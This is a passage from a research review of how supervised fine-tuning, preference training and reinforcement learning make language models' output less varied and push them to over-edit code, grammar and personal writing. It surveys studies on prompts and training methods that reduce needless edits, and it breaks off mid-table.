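SFT could also make writing more typical by bringing out preferences the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other subjects, then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. None of the training metaphors used the images they were looking for. Even so, the model repeatedly used certain images, and the most common one for time was a river. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39 per cent of the metaphors on that topic.

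The researchers then added one training example per topic. When these examples used the favourite images, the share rose to 69 per cent. When they used food images, as in "time is a sandwich", the model never adopted them. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

That conclusion is too strong. Five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough to teach the model the new image. Real SFT collections can contain millions of examples, so a phrase their writers like could easily recur that often. The experiment shows that the model learns a familiar pattern from fewer examples than an unfamiliar one.

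More direct evidence comes from prompting base models without fine-tuning them. When the prompt was only "Here is a metaphor about time", the Llama base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", the Llama model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs. A base model can therefore produce the narrow range of answers expected from a chatbot if the prompt sounds like a chatbot's reply.

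Recent base models may have learned to converge partly from chatbot-written text, which is now common on the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data contained more of this text. If so, some of the convergence in base models began with the tuning of earlier models. SFT also changed which image the model favoured. For nostalgia, the Llama base model favoured a time machine and the fine-tuned version a photograph. For language, the favourite changed from a bridge to a map. SFT made the model favour associations that the base model already had, but not always the strongest ones.

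Fortier and colleagues also compared 50 answers to each of 100 open questions at successive stages of tuning. Similarity was already high after SFT, but they left out base models, so the comparison doesn't show how much SFT contributed. DPO had a larger effect than the modest shift they describe. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, average similarity rose from 0.706 after SFT to 0.802 after DPO, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This removed about a third of the remaining difference between answers. In OLMo 3 7B, similarity rose only from 0.790 to 0.822.

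### The case for SFT as a separate cause

If the example answers used in SFT are alike, the model's answers should become alike, even if nobody compares two answers or rewards one of them.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model. The reasoning version's SFT examples came from only two other models. The chat version had further SFT on examples from a wider range of sources. Six more versions had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

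| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Chat | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The same methods reduced the diversity of answers at different stages, depending on the training examples. If SFT has already made a model's answers very similar, DPO has little diversity left to remove, so a small loss at DPO does not show that preference training is harmless. The chat version started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint and regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, so SFT on broader examples can make a model more varied.

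Some of these tasks were mathematics and coding problems, where more uniform answers can mean fewer mistakes. But in creative writing, the reasoning and chat versions lost about 63 per cent of the base model's diversity, while the versions with only reinforcement learning lost almost none. The reasoning version's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the base model's, though their meanings were more alike, so a loss of diversity doesn't reliably show that a model has adopted more typical wording.

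Experiments that varied the amount of SFT strengthen the case that it causes this drift. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote less varied stories when they had more SFT examples or fitted those examples more closely. Among released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base versions wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned versions wrote less varied stories. The tuned result may arise because larger models fit the SFT examples better, but those versions also had preference training.

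Springer and colleagues then changed what the model learned from the examples. During pretraining, they put notes on the topic and content in front of each document. During SFT, the model learned to write an answer that matched its notes, but not to imitate the examples' choice of notes. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between the tuned and base versions. Most of the narrowing in ordinary SFT therefore came from copying what the examples were about. A model editing a text has less room for that kind of narrowing, since the source already determines the content.

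SFT does not always narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small, already tuned models on people's answers to surveys. Before this training, answers from three of the four models matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and SFT moved both towards the human level. Training a model on varied examples should therefore make its output more varied.

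SFT is therefore a separate mechanism, but human preferences can still reach a model through it. Some of the SFT examples for OLMo 3's chat version came from GPT-4, which had already been through preference training. A model that imitates such answers can learn the traits raters liked without any preference training of its own.

### A mistaken attribution to RLHF

An early debate about narrow output shows how easy this distinction is to miss. In November 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published a post called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". It described mode collapse, the tendency to give the same few answers repeatedly, in text-davinci-002. This tuned version of GPT-3 put much more probability on its top answers than the base model did.

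*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) was originally written on the assumption that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and it now opens with a correction. The model was one of the FeedME models, which OpenAI trained with SFT on highly rated answers instead. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models' predictions were more spread out than those of base models.

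The correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause in text-davinci-002, but not the taste of the people who rated the answers.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The essays written with InstructGPT were less varied as a group and repeated more of the same five-word phrases. GPT-3 had no significant effect. This was early evidence that tuning can make people's writing more alike, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which training stage is responsible.

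*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a more recent study of em dashes, has a similar limit because it uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all tuning. It concludes that this tuning determines how often a model uses the dash. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words, compared with an average of 3.2 in a sample of human essays. Four dashes are too few to estimate the base model's rate well. Still, the tuned Llama models used none in about 40,000 words of other essays, so tuning does not push every model towards the same chatbot mannerisms.

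### What free writing can and cannot show about editing

Free-writing experiments measure only the prior in the earlier mixture, but an edit also depends on λ, the weight on the source. SFT could change the prior or λ, with very different results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that SFT raises the prior probability of "wildfire" after "The rumour spread like" from 0.6 to 0.8. With λ at 0.95, the chance that the model replaces the author's "damp" rises from 3 to 4 per cent, and the chance of at least one replacement in a passage with 20 such words rises from 46 to 56 per cent. If SFT instead leaves the prior at 0.6 and lowers λ to 0.80, the chance of at least one replacement rises from 46 to 92 per cent. With greedy decoding, the model would keep "damp" in both cases, because even with the prior at 0.8 it replaces the word only when λ is below about 0.44.

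A modest drift towards typical text therefore adds little over-editing in a model that still gives the source a high weight. SFT could do more harm by teaching the model to rewrite text when asked to correct it, which no story-writing test would detect. The continuation experiments are closer to editing, because they show tuned models losing an author's style even when the prompt contains the author's text. But a continuation doesn't change any of the author's words, so a model could fail to continue a *New Yorker* story in the right voice and still correct the story's punctuation without changing anything else.

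## How much over-editing goes away when only the request changes?

Rewording a request doesn't change a model's training, so a model that stops over-editing when asked to change less could already make small edits and had treated the original request as permission to do more. If it still makes the same kinds of needless change after a clear instruction, the wording of the request was only part of the cause.

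### One extra clause in a coding request

Zhu and colleagues compared their basic request, "Fix and complete my function", with the same request plus the preservation instruction. They did this in 50 settings, each a particular model with or without reasoning.

The extra clause lowered excess edit distance in all 50. The average fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. In a 100-token function, that is roughly 13 tokens of excess change instead of 20. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7 per cent, so the models had not needed the larger edits to make the code work.

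| Model | Excess with the basic request | Excess with the preservation instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 33% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 0.344 | 0.165 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B (2507 version), no reasoning | 0.304 | 0.296 | 2% |

Over-editing varied more between models than between prompts. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess that Claude Opus 4.7 had without it. Both models received the same basic request, so its ambiguity cannot explain why GPT-5.5 made larger repairs. Their training must have given them different defaults, although these results don't show at which stage.

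The clause is also mild, because it leaves the word "complete" in the request. Zhu and colleagues tried stricter wordings on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

| Request to Qwen3-14B | Excess edit distance | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
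| Stay within a budget of three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The three-line budget reveals roughly how long the repair should be, since no correct repair in this benchmark needs more than two lines. Asking for the smallest possible patch doesn't reveal the length, but it still removed more than 70 per cent of the excess, so most of this model's over-editing depended on how the request was worded.

The damaged code can also affect how a model interprets the task. Models over-edited most when the bug was in a slice, an expression that selects part of a list. They repaired 87 per cent of these bugs, so the bugs were not especially hard, but the average excess was 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can treat one wrong token as a sign of a wider problem, such as unsafe indexing. It would then have less reason to preserve the rest of the function, and the preservation instruction may work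 partly by implying that the rest is sound.

### Reasoning and model size

Reasoning can help a model notice that a small repair is enough, but it can also lead the model to add more. Zhu and colleagues compared functions that each model repaired both with and without reasoning. They found that reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most models with the basic request. With the preservation instruction, it reduced them for Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but increased them for DeepSeek V3.2.

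OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a higher excess with reasoning than without it under the basic request (0.395 versus 0.327), but a lower one under the preservation instruction (0.226 versus 0.285). GPT-5 showed the same reversal between its high and minimal reasoning settings. These averages include every repair that passed, so they cover slightly different functions for each version. Still, the pattern makes sense if reasoning helps a model carry out whatever it takes the task to be. That explanation would also fit the copying test described earlier, where the instruction was explicit and longer reasoning improved accuracy.

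Larger models did not reliably make smaller repairs. Zhu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder family from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. With the basic request, excess edit distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion, although larger models generally repaired more functions. The smallest models repaired too few functions to compare easily with the others. The preservation instruction reduced excess edits across the family, so the larger models could also make smaller edits than they did by default.

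### Asking for minimal edits in grammar correction

In grammar correction, a stricter request removes many needless edits but also some that the writer needs. Karpo and Chernodub tested five prompts on 4,384 sentences, mostly from learners' essays. In the plain prompt, they asked for all grammar and spelling errors to be fixed. In the minimal-edit prompt, they asked for the smallest possible correction of each error, with no paraphrasing or changes of style. In the other three, they added eight worked examples, a list of 25 error categories, or both.

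With the minimal-edit prompt, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 45.3 to 56.4 per cent, while its recall fell from 46.9 to 27.6 per cent. The table converts two models' precision and recall into numbers of edits for every 100 the annotators made.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B, matching edits | Qwen3-8B, other edits | Claude Opus 4.6, matching edits | Claude Opus 4.6, other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47 | 57 | 51 | 38 |
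| Minimal-edit | 28 | 21 | 31 | 13 |
| Minimal-edit with category list | 27 | 25 | 34 | 16 |
| Minimal-edit with examples | 30 | 22 | 41 | 21 |
| Minimal-edit with both | 30 | 22 | 41 | 21 |

Asking for minimal edits cut the edits that matched nothing by more than 60 per cent in both models, but it also cut the matching edits by about 40 per cent. The instruction seems to have made the models less likely to edit at all, as well as more selective. For Claude Opus 4.6 the two effects nearly cancelled out, and F0.5 fell from 56.2 to 55.8. The other six models gained between 1.1 and 10.9 points.

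Some of the lost matches may not be mistakes, because the annotators did not always make minimal edits. In one example that Karpo and Chernodub took from the same collection, the annotator changed "in faster respond" to "in rapid response". A model that followed the instruction strictly would change "respond" to "response" but keep "faster", and would lose credit for doing so.

The examples helped Claude Opus 4.6 match the annotators' corrections, raising its matching edits from 31 to 41, but its other edits also rose, from 13 to 21. Two of the eight examples left the text unchanged and others changed it freely, so they encouraged both restraint and editing.

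Karpo and Chernodub meant the category list to limit the model to real errors. Adding it to the examples raised F0.5 for only two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. One possible reason is that the list encourages polishing. It illustrates "wrong verb choice" by replacing "ambulate" with "walk", but "ambulate" is unusual, not incorrect. A model that generalized from this example could also replace "damp" with "wildfire".

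They then refined the prompts with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested one change at a time. For Google's models, they dropped the open-ended categories for word choice, banned synonym swaps and described every unnecessary edit as a mistake. When sentences were given in batches of 15, this prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's precision from 55.8 to 65.5 per cent and lowered its recall from 53.1 to 42.4 per cent. The same prompt nearly stopped Qwen3-8B from editing, and its recall fell from 24.8 to 6.8 per cent.

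The best result came from Gemini 3.1-Pro on a separate test set. With the plain prompt, about 47 per cent of its edits matched no reference correction. With the refined prompt and batches of 15, this fell to 18 per cent, the same as for the model that Staruch and colleagues had fine-tuned for minimal editing. Gemini's F0.5 was 78.3, compared with 78.7 for the fine-tuned model.

So a general-purpose model can be about as restrained as a specialist without any change to its weights. But an ordinary user could not have written the refined prompt. For each model they tuned, Karpo and Chernodub scored about 100 candidate prompts against annotated sentences, so the prompts could reflect the annotators' habits. On an older test set, CoNLL-2014, the refined prompts slightly lowered F0.5 for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

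### Correcting many sentences at once

Karpo and Chernodub put several sentences in each request to save time and money, and found this often reduced over-editing too. They tested batches of up to 120 sentences, using the prompt with both examples and categories.

| Model | Sentences left unchanged, sent singly → in batches of 120 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% → 80.7% | 55.1% → 65.9% | 32.8% → 11.4% |
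| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 33.8% → 50.5% | 59.0% → 64.9% | 52.5% → 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% → 51.3% | 66.5% → 69.0% | 41.3% → 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.6% → 48.0% | 62.7% → 64.4% | 36.5% → 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.2% → 34.8% | 54.7% → 53.4% | 53.1% → 53.3% |

The effect is large for Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.1-Pro but small or mixed for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left slightly more sentences unchanged in the largest batches, but its average number of changed words per sentence rose from 1.19 to 1.30 because it edited some sentences more heavily. Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration only once, so small differences deserve little weight. They also report two different precision figures, 57.8 and 55.1 per cent, for Qwen3-8B with this prompt and single sentences.

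They suggest, without testing it, that batching works by diluting attention. The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens in a text add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less weight for each token. They propose that a model correcting a single sentence can give it enough attention to polish it, while a model correcting many can give each one only enough to fix the obvious errors.

The idea that a longer text reduces editing by diluting the model's attention is hard to reconcile with research on copying. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the attention heads that copy tokens, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. If a longer text weakened attention to the source in the same way, the model should change more of the original wording. Diluted attention could reduce editing only if it disrupted the search for improvements more than it disrupted copying.

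A model's own earlier corrections might explain the effect better. Once it has returned several sentences with few or no changes, those sentences act as demonstrations for the rest, much as one extra demonstration stopped PaLM from correcting text it should have copied. A long numbered list may also look more like a routine proofreading task than a request for help with style.

If earlier corrections act as demonstrations, a model should edit less towards the end of a batch, and it should edit a given sentence more heavily after sentences that needed a lot of correction. If only dilution matters, the amount of editing should depend on the length of the batch but not on how faulty the other sentences are. To test this, one could use a procedure that Karpo and Chernodub propose, surrounding a single target sentence with other faulty sentences and discarding the corrections to those other sentences.

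### Do needless edits vary from one attempt to the next?

Goto and colleagues' edit-level majority voting, which also needs no retraining, keeps only the edits that recur across eight samples. It gave Qwen3-8B an F0.5 of 68.7 on the test set that Karpo and Chernodub later used. With Karpo and Chernodub's refined prompt, the same model scored 68.8 in one attempt, correcting five sentences at a time. It had scored about 56 with the plain prompt.

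Voting works best on edits that vary between samples, but this doesn't rule out a pull towards typical text. If the pull always led the model to replace "damp" with "wildfire", that edit would often win the vote. But many words have several common alternatives, and the fluency prior can make all of them more likely than the author's word, so the replacement can vary between samples.

Suppose a model gives the source a weight of 0.5 and the prior gives a total probability of 0.8 to words other than the author's. The model then replaces the author's word in 40 per cent of samples. If it always uses the same replacement, that word appears in at least five of eight samples about 17 per cent of the time. If it chooses equally among four replacements, each appears in only 10 per cent of samples, and the chance that any of them appears in at least five of eight is about 0.2 per cent. Voting therefore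 removes nearly all the changes when there are four replacements, even though the model changes the author's word just as often.

Edits that vary are evidence against a pull towards one particular wording, but they fit a pull towards a range of common wordings. They also fit a model that has learned to make visible improvements and has many ways to do so. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by checking whether the replacements are more probable than the original words. A model that has learned to make visible improvements should sometimes choose less probable words.

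### Asking a model to keep the author's voice

Personal stories make it easier to see whether an instruction changes the direction of a model's edits or only their size. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 first-person narratives, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, with an average length of 244 words. The study used three prompts: improve the story while preserving its meaning, just rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

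He measured 13 style features, including contractions, first-person pronouns, word length and vocabulary variety. When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each feature in the same direction. They used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words, more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation. The directions were the same when the prompt said only "rewrite", so the polishing did not depend on the word "improve".

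Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the shift by 32 per cent but left its direction largely unchanged. The instruction was better at preventing additions, such as dramatic phrasing, than at protecting features the models tended to remove from stories, such as contractions and the first person.

None of these prompts asked for a minimal edit, so most of the changes are not over-editing in the strict sense. Even the voice-preserving prompt asked for improvement, which could reasonably include replacing some informal phrases. The 13 features also overlap (several measure variety of vocabulary), so their agreement is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be. But van Nuenen also cites Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), who found that even prompts asking only for minimal edits or grammar corrections could make writing more formal and impersonal, with sharply fewer first-person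 expressions.

Models also make recurring changes when correcting grammar in other languages. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?*, identified five patterns of overcorrection tied to features of Ukrainian. These patterns suggest learned habits rather than random slips, although some could come from gaps in the models' knowledge of Ukrainian.

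The changes to the personal stories do not obviously fit the fluency prior. Contractions are normal in informal stories, so a model that predicted the most likely wording in context should usually keep them. Longer words and a more varied vocabulary also seem unlikely to make the text more predictable. The changes look more like a shift to a polished register that the models use whatever the source sounds like, which a preference for visible improvement would produce. However, edited prose is also common in pretraining data, and a request to "improve" a story may lead a model to predict that kind of prose. Measuring how predictable each version is under a base model would help to show which explanation is right.

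### Why a better prompt does not identify the cause

Telling a model to preserve the text could reduce over-editing whatever the cause, so a reduction does not favour either explanation. If the model's edits still change the text in the same direction despite the instruction, that suggests a learned tendency, but the model could have learned it in either pretraining or later training.

Preference training may be part of why the instruction works, because it also rewards models for doing what users ask. The experiments on code, grammar and personal stories used tuned models, so they can't separate two possible effects of tuning, a stronger tendency to polish and a better ability to suppress it on request.

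Testing the same two prompts on successive versions of one model could show whether preference training only changes how the model interprets an ambiguous request or strengthens the pull towards polished text itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SFT model has an excess edit distance of 0.10 with the basic request and 0.05 with the preservation instruction. After preference training, the figures might become 0.20 and 0.05 if only the interpretation changed, or 0.20 and 0.10 if the pull became stronger. A study that used only the basic request would find the same increase in both cases.

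## What happens when models are trained to edit less?

Further training can change a model's habits, while a prompt can only work with existing ones. If researchers train the same model twice and vary one thing, such as the share of examples that need no correction, they can see whether it makes the model edit more or less.

### Examples that need no correction

Staruch and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Gemma 2, an instruction-tuned Google model with 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on two collections of learners' sentences paired with human corrections. About a third of the sentences have no errors, so the source and the correction are identical.

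They trained one version of the model without these unchanged pairs, one with the natural mix, and one with extra unchanged pairs made from the human corrections. The third version still learned to turn "Alice have a cat" into "Alice has a cat", but it also saw "Alice has a cat" as a source, with the same sentence as the answer. They then tested each version on about 4,400 other sentences, two-thirds of which contained errors. The last two columns convert precision and recall into numbers of edits for every 100 the annotators made.

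| Unchanged pairs in training | Precision | Recall | Matching edits | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 58.8% | 59 | 38 |
| About a third | 69.0% | 57.1% | 57 | 26 |
| About 60% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 53 | 21 |

Keeping the error-free sentences removed nearly a third of the unmatched edits and very few of the matching ones. Adding extra unchanged pairs worked less well, because it removed almost as many matching edits as unmatched ones.

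A simplified example shows why training only on sentences with errors encourages needless edits. Suppose every training sentence has ten words, one of which is wrong, and the model can't tell which one by reading. If it has copied the first nine words unchanged, the tenth must be wrong. If a third of the training sentences have no error, the chance that the tenth word is wrong drops to 17 per cent, and if 60 per cent have no error, it drops to 6 per cent.

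Gemma can read the sentence, so this pressure probably matters most when a phrase is correct but slightly odd, like "spread like damp". A model trained without any examples where the right answer is to leave the text alone has to change something, and an unusual phrase is the obvious candidate.

The three training sets also differed in size, from about 42,000 pairs to 105,000. More training data could raise precision, but it would be unlikely to lower recall as well. The errors-only set reflects earlier practice, when researchers removed unchanged pairs because older networks trained from scratch corrected too little. Staruch and colleagues argue that current language models need the opposite treatment.

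### Ending with correct sentences

In a second experiment, they trained Gemma 2 first on the faulty sentences in the better collection, then on the correct ones. This final stage had only about 10,600 examples, and in each one the target output was the original text, unchanged. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights.

| Learning rate in the last stage, as a share of the normal rate | Matching edits per 100 by annotators | Other edits per 100 by annotators |
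|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58 | 30 |
| 4% | 56 | 25 |
| 6% | 49 | 17 |
| 8% | 40 | 12 |
| 10% | 25 | 6 |

Going from 2 to 4 per cent removed about five unmatched edits and two matching ones. Going from 8 to 10 per cent removed about five more unmatched edits, but also 15 matching ones. The first edits to disappear were therefore mostly ones the annotators had not made.

The last stage contains no examples of errors, so it can't teach the model to recognize them. It mainly makes the model less likely to edit, which corresponds to a higher weight on the source in the earlier mixture. Even a brief stage at a tenth of the normal rate nearly stopped the model from correcting errors, so its tendency to edit seems easy to change.

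SFT can also pass on one model's editing standards to another. While preparing the data, Staruch and colleagues had a Llama model restore normal spacing in the human corrections, and it also made other changes to 6 to 8 per cent of them. Adding these altered pairs to the training data of three models raised recall by 0.65 to 0.80 percentage points, whereas adding the human annotators' versions of the same pairs lowered it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Most of Llama's changes repaired errors that the annotators had missed, so its influence here was largely good. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because Llama had also altered some of the test corrections. But a model that over-edits could pass on that tendency in the same way.

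### Judging one edit at a time

Ordinary preference training compares whole answers, which is a crude way to teach minimal editing. Take the faulty sentence "She have big influence on me" and two corrections:

- She has big influence on me.
- She has a big impact on me.

The first version lacks a needed "a". The second adds it but also needlessly replaces "influence" with "impact". Training encourages both changes if the second version is preferred and discourages both if the first is.

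Edit-wise preference optimization, Liang and colleagues' method of judging edits separately, can in principle encourage "a" and discourage "impact" in the same sentence.

Staruch and colleagues list the results of this method beside their own. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters trained this way had a precision of 78.2 per cent and a recall of 68.1 per cent on a standard test of learners' writing. Gemma 2, trained only by SFT with the correct sentences last, had 79.9 and 68.9 per cent. On the older CoNLL-2014 test, the Mistral model had the higher F0.5, 70.3 to 69.2.

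These scores show that a model can learn to edit less either from preferences about edits or from well-chosen examples. They can't show which method is better, because the two models differ in age and size. Measuring how much the edit-wise method reduced over-editing would require the same Mistral model's score without it.

### Rewarding restraint in grammar and argument

Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to teach a model to edit less, because a program can reward the model for leaving good text alone. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same request, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

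Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to correct Chinese sentences. They started with two rounds of SFT. The first used nearly 1.6 million pairs, from which they had removed every error-free sentence, and the second used a smaller set in which about half the sentences had errors. The model learned to write out its reasoning before each correction. In the reinforcement learning stage, it received these rewards:

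| Source sentence | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Leaves it unchanged | 4 or 6 |
| Correct | Changes it | −0.1 |
| Faulty | Corrects it | 2.1 |
| Faulty | Changes it, but it is still wrong | 0.1 |
| Faulty | Leaves it unchanged | −0.05 |

The top reward is 4 in their formula, but they also write that they chose 6 because it gave a better F0.5.

These numbers seem to favour restraint strongly. Suppose the model can always repair an error, and let q be the probability that the sentence is already correct. With a top reward of 4, the average reward is 4q − 0.05(1 − q) for leaving the sentence unchanged and 2.1(1 − q) − 0.1q for editing it. Leaving it unchanged has the higher average reward whenever q is above about 34 per cent.

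But GRPO weakens this effect because it divides the rewards by their spread among the attempts at each sentence. For a correct sentence, the attempts earn either 4 or −0.1, but after rescaling, the gap is the same as if they had earned 1 or 0. The same happens with a faulty sentence that the model either repairs or leaves. The threshold therefore moves to about 50 per cent, and the unusually large reward for leaving text alone matters much less than its size suggests.

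Li and colleagues tested the model on two collections of sentences by native speakers, one from the same source as their training data and one that was new. The table again gives the number of edits for every 100 made by annotators.

| Training | Familiar source, matching edits | Familiar source, other edits | New source, matching edits | New source, other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without reasoning | 37 | 20 | 43 | 24 |
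| SFT with reasoning | 46 | 33 | 42 | 45 |
| SFT with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 47 | 30 | 48 | 29 |

Reinforcement learning cut unmatched edits by about a third on the new source and increased matching edits. More than 95 per cent of the sentences in that source contain an error, so the model must have made better choices within faulty sentences. Leaving correct sentences alone can't explain most of the gain.

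Even so, the version that never learned to reason made the fewest unmatched edits in both tests. Reinforcement learning removed only part of the over-editing that came with reasoning. The training examples may have contributed to this over-editing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the second round of SFT, and in earlier work its corrections had a precision of only 19 per cent on the familiar source. Li and colleagues used another model to keep only the examples whose reasoning led to the right correction, so Qwen had little chance to learn R1's bad corrections, but it could still have learned to search every sentence for faults.

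In other kinds of editing, the writer wants some wording to change, and the problem is limiting how much else changes. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to revise arguments that are toxic, unclear or not seriously meant (*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An earlier method rewarded the quality of the whole revised argument, and its changes were often scattered and altered the meaning. A person who wanted to accept only some of the changes often couldn't, because they depended on one another.

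Their reward instead has two parts:

R = α · (appropriateness of the revised argument) + (1 − α) · (share of edits that look human)

The weight α sets the balance between the parts. An edit counts as human-looking only if it passes three automatic checks. It must keep the sentence's meaning about as well as human edits do, leave the sentence no less fluent, and have a sequence of kept, deleted and added words that resembles those in real revisions. The program that scores the argument applies only the edits that pass, so the model gains nothing from edits that fail, even if they would improve the argument.

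Ziegenbein and colleagues report that the edits were more human-like than those of earlier methods, and that several rounds of editing made the arguments nearly as appropriate as a full rewrite did. But the reward depends on the share of edits that pass, so a model that makes twenty acceptable edits can score as well as one that makes two. The reward therefore teaches the model to make edits that a writer can accept or reject one by one, but doesn't directly teach it to make fewer edits.

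### Four ways to teach smaller repairs

For code, Zhu and colleagues compared four training methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. They planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs, and trained the model to repair them with one of these methods:

- SFT: the model imitated the exact reversal of the planted bugs.
- Rejection-sampled SFT: the model wrote eight repairs of each program and then imitated up to three of them, the ones that passed the tests with the smallest edits.
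- DPO: the model learned to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning: the model made 16 attempts at each program and received a reward for each.

The reward for a repair that passes the tests is

r = 0.1 − E

where E is the excess edit distance. A repair that fails receives −0.2. A perfect minimal fix therefore earns 0.1. Renaming a variable in nine places of a 100-token function has an excess of 0.09 and earns 0.01. Adding a 25-token check has an excess of about 0.20 and earns −0.10. If the excess is above 0.3, a working repair scores worse than a broken one.

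They then tested the models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as a swapped "min" and "max". They also measured general coding ability with LiveCodeBench, on which the model had scored 32.6 per cent before this training.

| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
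| Rejection-sampled SFT | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The SFT model has the smallest excess, but that figure covers only repairs that passed, and more than half of its repairs failed on new bugs. It had apparently learned to reverse particular bugs but not the general rule of changing as little as possible. Its general coding score also fell by nearly half.

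Rejection-sampled SFT avoided that collapse but left more over-editing than SFT on exact reversals. Even on familiar bugs, its excess was 0.100, compared with 0.002. It trained the model on its own repairs, so if all eight attempts at a program changed too much, the model still learned from one of them.

Reinforcement learning was the only method that kept edits small on new bugs without harming general coding. The model made 16 attempts at each program during reinforcement learning, compared with eight for DPO and rejection-sampled SFT. But when Zhu and colleagues cut the number to eight, the excess fell to 0.030 and the pass rate fell only to 76.3 per cent, so the extra attempts don't explain the method's advantage. One likely reason for it is that reinforcement learning keeps scoring new attempts as the model changes, whereas DPO uses pairs collected before training started.

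The models also made smaller edits when repairing real bugs in Java, although they were trained on artificial bugs in Python. The average number of tokens changed by a passing repair fell from 51.9 to 35.3 in the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 40.3 to 34.5 in the one with 14 billion. Pass rates hardly changed, but they were only about 7 and 15 per cent, so the averages cover the few bugs that the models could repair. Zhu and colleagues call the models before this training "base", but they were instruct models, already tuned to follow instructions.

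The model needed only a small adjustment to learn to edit less. Zhu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With a rank of 64, the excess on new bugs was 0.051, about the same as when they trained all the weights. They conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference about style rather than a new coding skill. This agrees with the prompt experiments, in which models could make smaller edits when asked.

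### Did a reward for correctness increase over-editing?

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with rewards that left out part of the formula. These are the results on new bugs:

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess |
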